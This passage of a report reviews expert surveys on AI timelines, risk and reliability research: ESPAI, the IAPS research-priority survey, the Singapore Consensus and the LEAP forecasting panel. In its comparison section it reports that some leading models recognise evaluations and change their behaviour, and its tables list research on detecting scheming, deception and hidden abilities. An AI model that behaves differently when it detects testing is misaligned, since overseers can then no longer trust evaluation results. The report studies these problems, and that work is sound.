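The 2023 survey also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For six of them, more than half of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The spread of false information, e.g., through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing one of these ratings. The six also included authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. Like misinformation in the AAAI survey, many of these harms can occur without an AI system malfunctioning.

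### The pace of progress

In 2016, ESPAI asked respondents whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their careers. Sixty-five percent said the second half, 11% said the first, and 24% saw little difference. These answers partly describe one unusual period. For someone who entered the field in 2006, the second half started around 2011, just before neural networks began to win the main image recognition competitions.

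The 2016 respondents also rated how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to this argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up further progress in AI, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Twelve per cent thought the argument "quite likely" to be correct, 17% thought it "likely", and 21% gave it about even odds. The other half considered it unlikely or quite unlikely.

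In another question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Most respondents in 2016 evidently expected acceleration, but over decades. The timing matters for alignment because people would have much less time to find and fix problems if the increase came within two years.

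In 2023, respondents also chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that 27% chose the current speed and 15.6% chose "much faster", about three times the share that chose "much slower".

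| Preferred pace over the next five years (2023) | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

More respondents wanted faster progress (38%) than slower progress (35%). Twice as many wanted safety research to have higher priority as wanted slower progress. A large share must have thought that society could do more about safety without slowing the field, which resembles the view of the AAAI respondents who opposed halting work on AGI.

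Respondents who chose the "current" speed in October 2023 were endorsing that year's pace and might not endorse the pace of a later year.

### The forecasts for capability

Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, assuming that science continues without major disruption. In 2016, they gave it a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years after the survey. Grace's preliminary date from the 2022 survey was 2059, later revised to 2060. In 2023, the date was 2047, 24 years away, and respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027.

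In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress*. Respondents gave a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do currently, would exist by 2060. The survey included both people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI and people contacted for the first time, and the new respondents' beliefs about advanced AI were similar to those of the 2016 respondents. Expectations for human-level AI had barely moved since 2016, but researchers now expected several near-term milestones sooner.

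The exact dates are less reliable than the size of the change. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the dates depend on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Respondents also gave far later dates when asked about the automation of all occupations. The 2023 forecast was 2116, but it too had moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey.

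AI Impacts also notes that individuals disagreed a lot. The aggregate date of 2047 combines answers from people who expected HLMI within a few years and people who thought it was at least a century away.

### Whether respondents expected capability to come first

The 2023 survey's questions about 2028 provide the best evidence that many researchers expected AI to do substantial technical work before it could dependably explain itself. The aggregate forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch, and the same for downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Only a fifth of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for a system's choices.

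This comparison requires caution because the capability figures are probabilities averaged over many respondents, while the figure on explanation is the share of respondents whose answer was above a threshold. For example, if 20% of a group gives an event a 90% chance and the rest give it a 40% chance, only a fifth of the group considers the event more likely than not, but the average probability is 50%. In the survey, most respondents called explanation unlikely, so the average was probably below 50%, but it can't be calculated from the published share.

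The explanation question also set a higher standard. A capability only had to be feasible for one of the best-resourced laboratories, while explanations had to be available to users of typical systems. Almost any technology would meet the first standard before the second, so respondents might have given an earlier date if AI Impacts had asked when a leading laboratory could build one system that accurately explained its choices.

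It is even harder to tell whether researchers expect explanation to come before or after HLMI. The question about whether users would know a system's reasons covered only 2028. A researcher who doubted that they would by then could have expected this to change by 2035, twelve years before the aggregate date for HLMI, or never to change, and would have given the same answer either way. The only later date, 2043, was in the question about traits, which doesn't settle the order because surprising behaviour can still be explained accurately afterwards.

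The alignment questions contain no dates. Most respondents in 2023 considered alignment harder than other problems in AI, but this does not mean they expected it to take longer to solve, since the time needed also depends on how many people work on a problem and when they start. It is also unclear which "other problems" respondents had in mind. If they compared alignment with improving image recognition, we cannot infer from their answers whether alignment would be solved before or after HLMI, which may be the hardest problem in the field.

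The survey's questions about disaster come closest to addressing what would happen if AI systems became capable before they became reliable. One asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer in 2023 was 10%. Two similar questions, one about advances in AI generally and one limited to the next hundred years, each had a median of 5%. According to AI Impacts' summary, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

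A 10% chance of losing control of AI this badly is high for a technology that people intend to use everywhere, but it also means the median respondent thought the worst outcome would probably not happen. Someone who called alignment "much harder" than other problems could hold this view if they expected people to solve it in time, to manage without a complete solution, or to suffer serious failures short of catastrophe. The question does not distinguish between these possibilities, which have very different implications for reliability.

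Opinions about the overall effects of HLMI were similarly mixed. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents therefore expected a good outcome overall but saw a real possibility of disaster.

### Academia, industry and region

AI Impacts describes group comparisons for the arrival of HLMI and the risk of extinction. In 2023, respondents in academia and industry both gave median probabilities of at least 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, as did those who had done their undergraduate degrees in the United States, Europe and Asia. Concern was therefore not confined to one sector or region, but the groups could still differ considerably in how likely they thought such an outcome was.

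Region made more difference to capability forecasts. In 2016, Asian respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for North Americans. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates again expected HLMI earlier than respondents as a whole. They also gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Some of them may have thought earlier arrival would leave less time to make AI safe, but group medians cannot show whether those who expected HLMI earliest were also the most worried.

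These comparisons don't cover explanation, the difficulty of alignment or the priority of safety research, and answers on those topics may not follow the same pattern. Industry researchers, for instance, might expect slower progress on explanation if they know more about the failures of deployed products, or faster progress if they have seen promising internal tools. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the full set of anonymised responses, so other researchers could calculate the differences if the data include each person's sector and region.

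AI Impacts also checked whether prior interest in the subject affected the answers on extinction. About 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Concern about extreme outcomes therefore extended beyond a few committed specialists, but many of the people who expressed it had, by their own account, hardly considered the question before.

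## A survey on which reliability problems can be solved

ESPAI treated alignment as a single problem and asked conference authors how hard they thought it was. IAPS divided reliability and security into 105 research areas and asked specialists how much solving each one would reduce harm, and whether $10 million would buy significant progress on it. The specialists responded between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025.

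This survey covered "reliability" in a broad sense. The subject was described to respondents on the opening page as "assurance and reliability", while IAPS presented the same study at the 2025 ICML conference as a survey of "safety and security" priorities. Most of the areas in the survey concern severe harm from advanced AI, and few concern everyday errors.

### How IAPS chose the areas and the raters

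IAPS took most of its initial list from a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of language models. It kept only technical work on models and their immediate surroundings, and excluded laws and company policies. About 15 experts suggested changes in October and November 2024, and a small group tested the questionnaire in December. The final list had 20 categories, such as robustness and privacy, each with several research areas.

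IAPS mainly invited researchers who were first authors on publications it had picked as examples of work in each area. Of the 515 people invited, 53 (10.3%) answered, though IAPS gives the rate as 10.6%. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. Many presumably rated their own research areas, and because the survey was anonymous, IAPS could not check whether this biased the scores.

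The respondents gave 546 assessments, about ten per person and 5.2 per area. IAPS ranked 76 areas and left out the 29 that had two or fewer ratings on either scale. The omitted areas included everything under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models, such as robots. Their absence from the ranking doesn't show that specialists considered them unimportant.

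### How the two scales combine

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that resolving an area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. IAPS defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of additional investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

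IAPS then calculated a "promise" score for each area:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability

For example, nine people rated tools that monitor what agents do. Their ratings averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Multiplying these averages gives a score of 19.7 out of a possible 25, which put the area fourth.

Multiplying the two ratings favors areas with balanced ratings, so an area with 4 on both scales scores 16, while one with 5 and 3 scores 15. The importance statement assumes a complete solution, but the tractability statement requires only a significant advance. An area could therefore score 5 on both even if $10 million would prevent just a small part of the harm. The product is a rough way to sort research areas and doesn't estimate how much harm the money would prevent.

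### The leading areas

The table gives the ten highest scores, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
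| 3 | Testing whether models can deceive, scheme, persuade or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Automatically monitoring what agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing models' hacking skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding harmful abilities that models have but do not show in tests | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how agents cooperate with or exploit one another | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
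| 8 | Securing systems of many agents against attack | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating the cyber threat from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

Most of these areas would help people detect danger rather than make a system dependable. A test may show that a model can help someone design a weapon, but a developer still has to find a safeguard that works. A small team can also finish a test in two years, which probably raised the tractability scores for testing.

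Later evidence supports the importance of some of these dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025 and put dangerous AI capabilities among the most severe. But they rated the risks themselves, not how much progress research on each could make.

Predicting new abilities and understanding how language models reason both received the maximum importance score of 5.00, each from only three ratings. Tests for weapons-related abilities had the highest tractability score, at 4.33. The lowest-ranked area was a branch of deep-learning theory that studies how a model's error changes as training adjusts its parameters. It scored 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability, and no area scored lower on either scale.

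The areas closest to the qualities that AAAI asked about did much less well than the leading ones:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how certain a model should be of its answers | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 35 |
| Explaining why a model gave a particular output | 4.00 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 40 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 51 |
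| Proving mathematically that a system meets its requirements | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 54 |
| Resisting small, deliberate changes to inputs | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 65 |
| Training models to draw on retrieved documents | 2.60 (5) | 3.75 (4) | 66 |

The last area, which aims to ground models in verified information, is the closest to factuality. The raters may have cared about false statements even though they gave the area a low importance score, because a chatbot that gives the wrong opening year for a library is unreliable but will not kill 100 people. They also thought the area fairly tractable, which is compatible with the doubts of AAAI's respondents, since research can make false statements rarer without solving factuality soon.

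### Where importance and tractability diverge

The largest gap between importance and tractability was for controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This area scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Securing the supply chain of hardware and software scored 4.57 and 3.00. Six of the ten largest gaps were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security.

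Extracting what a model internally represents as true, even when its output differs, matters more for factuality. It scored 4.25 for importance but 3.25 for tractability. IAPS concludes that areas with this kind of gap probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and recommends that governments consider funding them.

A few areas scored higher for tractability than for importance. Work on the theoretical limits of the transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 3.67 for tractability and 2.33 for importance. The three raters apparently thought that funding this work would produce results, but that the results would do little to prevent severe harm.

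The security gaps may have persisted. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected rankings from more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing model weights ranked eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective areas, where a shared hub of security resources ranked first.

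This is only a loose check on the earlier scores, because cost-effectiveness differs from tractability. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and standards for such testing came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers looked for signs that it had influenced the recommendations.

### Where the raters disagreed

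Opinion was most divided on designing AI systems so that people can prove they are safe. Only one set of answers fits the mean and variance of the twelve tractability ratings: five people strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. The average of 3.33 is mildly optimistic, but most respondents expected either substantial progress or almost none.

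Raters also disagreed about tracing a model's behaviour to particular parts of its internal network. Four of the ten most disputed areas concerned hardware and infrastructure, including the security of data centres.

Raters agreed most about finding abilities that models do not show in tests. All sixteen thought $10 million would bring significant progress, and four strongly agreed. The sixteen had chosen AI evaluation as one of their fields, so they may have been more optimistic than other specialists.

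### Why tractability is not a forecast

Research can make progress on a problem and still leave it far from solved. Suppose attackers get past a model's safeguards in 60% of attempts, and $10 million of research would reduce this to 30%. A rater could reasonably give the area a tractability rating of 5. But even at the 30% rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

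The question also depends on an investment that may never happen. If companies already spend far more than $10 million on a problem, it may improve quickly even though another $10 million would make little difference. Training models on feedback from other AI systems, for example, scored only 2.80. Some raters may have doubted the method, while others may have expected companies to develop it anyway.

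Because of the two-year limit, a rater who expected a breakthrough in security after five years of work could give it the same low score as someone who expected no breakthrough.

IAPS reports "broad optimism" because 52 of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable. This standard was easy to meet, since the average respondent rated about ten areas in fields they chose and needed to give only one of them at least 4 on both scales. The result is good evidence that specialists saw useful work to do, but it does not show that they expected AI systems to become reliable soon.

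### How much a few ratings can support

More than a third of the ranked areas, including six of the top ten, had only three or four importance ratings. Predicting new abilities ranked first, and all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have fallen from 21.25 to about 19.1, and it would have dropped to joint fourth.

IAPS acknowledges the problem and recommends treating the results as "directional" and as one piece of evidence among many. It tried to fill gaps by inviting another 45 specialists in February 2025. It also notes that its response rate was roughly comparable to those of similar surveys, which is a reasonable reply to criticism of the overall rate but does not make an average of three ratings more precise.

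The broad pattern is more credible than the exact ranks. Five areas of research on how to evaluate AI systems had at least 14 raters each, and all five finished in the top 25. The difference between 10th and 16th place matters little. For example, IAPS's shortlist of 15 was supposed to contain only areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but it included two that fell short on tractability and omitted two that qualified.

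### Comparison with the 2026 Singapore Consensus

Casper and Mindermann describe research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries discussed in May 2026. The writers combined proposals from existing reports and revised the text after several rounds of feedback. The contributors did not score the topics, and they did not all agree on how to prioritise them. We can check which priorities appear in both documents but can't compare their ranks.

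The two documents overlap considerably. Both emphasize testing models for dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities, finding abilities that models hide, monitoring agents, and making interactions between agents safe. The Consensus also supports hardware protections such as confidential computing, which IAPS's raters considered important but harder to advance.

The search for hidden abilities shows that a highly tractable problem will not necessarily get easier. Casper and Mindermann report that some leading models can now recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. IAPS's raters may have been right that research would produce better methods, but the models were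 changing at the same time.

The documents differ more on robustness. Casper and Mindermann treat defences against deliberate attacks as a priority, citing a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. They also report that developers have made successful attacks take much more work. In the IAPS survey, defences against jailbreaks ranked 51st, although only four people rated them.

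The Consensus also gives more attention to models that anyone can download and modify. One of its priorities is removing dangerous knowledge from these models so thoroughly that users cannot easily restore it. The closest area in the IAPS survey scored 3.00 on both scales and ranked 67th. Some of these differences may reflect events between early 2025 and mid-2026, but the documents also had different purposes. IAPS wanted to know what a modest grant could achieve, and a problem can deserve attention even if $10 million would barely affect it.

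The Consensus lists factuality as its own topic, under truthfulness and honesty. Casper and Mindermann report that leading models now hallucinate less, but that reducing false statements remains a research challenge. None of the 76 areas that IAPS ranked was devoted to hallucination, so its survey provides only indirect evidence of how tractable specialists considered the problem.

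## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to collect answers that people can check. Most of its questions come with precise rules for deciding the outcome. By contrast, no later event could show whether a specialist in the IAPS survey was right to give a research area a tractability rating of 4. LEAP's results run to July 2026, so they are more recent than those of the other surveys. Most concern capability, adoption and harm, but one question from 2025 was directly about hallucination and related failures.

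### Who answers and how the institute scores them

When the institute published its first results in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that the institute looked for experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at think tanks. It also let invitees recommend others. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists for the four professions took part, and the share was lowest for industry, at 3.5%.

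The experts who joined the panel differed from the invitees as a group. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a social movement some of whose members work on AI safety, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. The institute corrects for this by giving less weight to overrepresented groups, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can correct only for characteristics that the institute can observe. If people with strong opinions about AI are more willing to spend 44 minutes on a survey, the median time for experts, weighting by age or employer will not remove the resulting bias.

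Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. For questions about whether something will happen, the institute measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 and a 40% forecast scores 0.36. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

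Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until then, so the institute plans to find out who is accurate on short-range questions and whether those people have different expectations for the long run. Some questions, including the one about hallucination, have no outside data that could settle them, so the panel's own opinion on the closing date will decide the outcome.

### Which limitations experts expected to remain in 2030

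In the first wave, panel members described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The institute turned the most common answers into a list. In the second wave, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, it asked what percentage of LEAP's experts would agree at the end of 2030 that each one was a serious limitation of the best AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts:

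| Limitation | Median predicted share of experts calling it serious in 2030 | Middle half of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing their own limits and continuing to learn | 55% | 30–70% |
| Acting in the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalising to new situations | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
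| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

The median expert expected about a third of colleagues to consider hallucination a serious limitation in 2030. A quarter of the experts expected at least 60% to do so. Experts with low forecasts often wrote that hallucination had already become much less frequent, and that retrieval, tools and automatic checks would reduce it further. Several experts with high forecasts expected it to remain a recognised problem where errors have serious consequences, such as in medicine and law.

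The top item in the table is also about reliability. Panel members who worried about it wrote that models cannot reliably correct themselves or defer to a person when they should. Rabanser and colleagues would classify much of this under predictability, and failures to generalise under robustness. So these experts expected false statements to become a less serious problem sooner than models' inability to recognise them. The second problem may matter more to users. A lawyer can work with a model that invents one citation in fifty if it marks the doubtful ones, but otherwise has to check all fifty.

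These forecasts don't contradict the AAAI respondents who doubted that factuality would soon be solved. Factuality could still be unsolved in 2030, but with false statements too rare for most experts to call them a serious limitation. The AAAI survey was also earlier, and its respondents had a different mix of professions.

Some experts on the panel also cited reliability when forecasting how widely scientists would use AI. The panel expected the share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI to rise from about 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030. Experts with lower forecasts tended to suspect that unreliable and poorly understood systems would slow adoption. Others gave reasons unrelated to reliability, such as AI becoming too ordinary to mention in an abstract.

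### The dispute over the scenario question

The 35% is the predicted share of experts who will call hallucination serious, not the probability that it will be serious. The institute confused these two kinds of number when it reported on another question.

In its first wave, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave respondents three scenarios, describing slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The instructions counted a capability as achieved only if a system could do the work cheaply and, typically, at least as reliably as human professionals. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030.

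On average, the experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The middle half of answers for rapid progress ran from 10% to 30%. The first version of the paper reported the same 23% average for rapid progress.

To see the difference, consider an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway, because people will disagree about what they have seen. Her average expectation for the share is:

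0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

She should therefore answer 26%, although she thinks the probability is 20%. A colleague who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but expects 26% of the panel to be easily impressed, would also answer 26%.

In general, if p is the probability of rapid progress, a is the share who would choose "rapid" if it happened and b is the share who would choose it otherwise, the expected share is pa + (1 − p)b. We can work backwards from an answer of 23% to the probability behind it, but only by assuming values for a and b:

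| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Probability implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The original wording is correct in the first row, where every panelist recognises the right scenario, and could also be correct by coincidence for other values.

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, first noticed the mistake. Another member, titotal, set out the full argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and raised it with the institute, which then corrected three passages. The paper now reports that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

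The correction makes the report match the question, but respondents may have misread the question too. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. The published answers don't show whether most respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress, but if they did, the original wording was closer to what they meant than the corrected one.

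Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, defended asking about the panel's future opinion because the institute can reward accurate answers to that question, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. He also said the criticism had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, and titotal agreed that the rest of the results stood. titotal proposed asking for each expert's own probability first and then for a prediction about the panel. This would take respondents some extra time, but it would show what they believe and still provide a prediction to score.

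Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, which many experts might consider unlikely by 2030. Someone who expected less progress than this could only predict votes for "slow", so the 28% for slow progress doesn't show that anyone thought the slow scenario was likely to happen as described.

The institute's short summaries have also drawn criticism. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that a blog post about the fifth wave left out nuance in the full report. That wave included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test. Good Judgment maintains the official list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer.

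### Coding and automated research

The fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, was about AI research and development. The institute asked about an intelligence explosion indirectly, through questions on coding tests, hiring, company valuations and data centres.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The forecasts had varied widely, and the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

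A reader of the summary pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was five times the score of any earlier model but added only two problems to those already solved. By this account, much of the gain came from one model solving what had previously taken several, which is arguably as much a gain in consistency as in capability.

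In the second wave, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000. The median estimate was 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of about 30% or less, and another quarter gave about 81% or more.

The hiring and valuation questions show how far experts expected companies to hand work over to AI. At the time of the survey, people with up to a year of experience made up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, and the median expert expected little change through 2040. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. Such a company would presumably need AI that could do most of its work with very little supervision.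 But a valuation can also reflect a financial bubble, so this forecast is weak evidence of how reliable experts expected AI to become.

### Time horizons and general intelligence

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR measures mainly on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Most published figures use a 50% success rate, but the institute asked about 80%, which is a better guide to reliability.

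The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these medians:

| Group | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year by which AI has an even chance of 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

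Taken together, the experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling only every two and a half to three years. The medians may come from different people, and the questions were worded slightly differently, so we can't conclude that any one expert expected this slowdown. But some may have extended the recent trend for the nearer date and relied on general caution for the later one.

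Even 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If errors were independent, a system that completed eight-hour tasks 80% of the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 22 minutes. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that an expert with these expectations might expect dependable full-day work much later than 2030.

The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they ever do agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80%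 chance, with 2047 as the middle year.

These dates assume that the panel eventually agrees, so they leave out the 20% chance that it never does. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. By this estimate, AGI becomes more likely than not somewhat after 2050. The range of dates describes a typical expert's uncertainty, not disagreement between experts.

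In the same wave, panelists considered which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary doesn't rank these factors, so it doesn't show whether panelists considered unreliability a bigger obstacle than, for example, a shortage of computing power. In the comments from the second wave, some experts argued that more computing power and data would overcome AI's limitations. Others thought that the limitations were linked and that overcoming them would require entirely new architectures. Experts who hold this second view have reason to expect AGI and reliable systems to arrive together, but those who favor more computing power and data could expect either to come first.

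### How the panel changed its mind

The eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from an earlier wave. In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, panelists estimated how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. The scale places credit cards at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

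| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so a change in respondents can't explain the rise, though it might in ESPAI. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

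About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The rise in the average is therefore a small net shift among people who revised in both directions. The forecasts were also about impact, which may have little to do with reliability, because an unreliable technology can have an enormous impact if people use it anyway. This was the first question the panel repeated, so the earlier waves don't show whether experts had become more or less worried about hallucination.

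### Differences between the groups

The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on the 68 forecasts from the first three waves where a higher or lower number clearly meant more progress. Comparing all six pairs of groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance if the groups had identical opinions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* concludes that the professions do not differ systematically.

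This result seems to conflict with the 2025 interviews, in which staff of leading AI companies were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The groups are also small enough that the comparison could miss moderate differences, so it is better evidence against a large gap between professions than against a smaller one.

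Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from experts' on 69% of the same forecasts. They expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. For example, the median expert predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%. The main exception was drug discovery, where superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of 2040 sales of recently approved drugs, and experts expected 25%.

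By spring 2026, superforecasters expected both eight-hour tasks and AGI slightly earlier than experts did. They had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had. Perhaps they respond faster to new evidence, a skill that forecasting tournaments reward, but a few questions are not enough to establish this.

The public expected less progress than experts did on 71% of the forecasts. It also predicted that between 25% and 35% of experts would call each of the seven limitations serious, while experts' answers ranged from 20% for memory to 55% for systems knowing their own limits.

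Disagreement within each group was much larger than between professions. On questions where experts could express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from differences between individual experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Major harms

When the institute launched the panel, it listed AI safety among the topics for future waves. None of the first ten waves was mainly about making AI systems safe or reliable. The closest was the ninth, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks.

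The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of whether an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage will occur before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters thought there was a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and 50% by 2035. For experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

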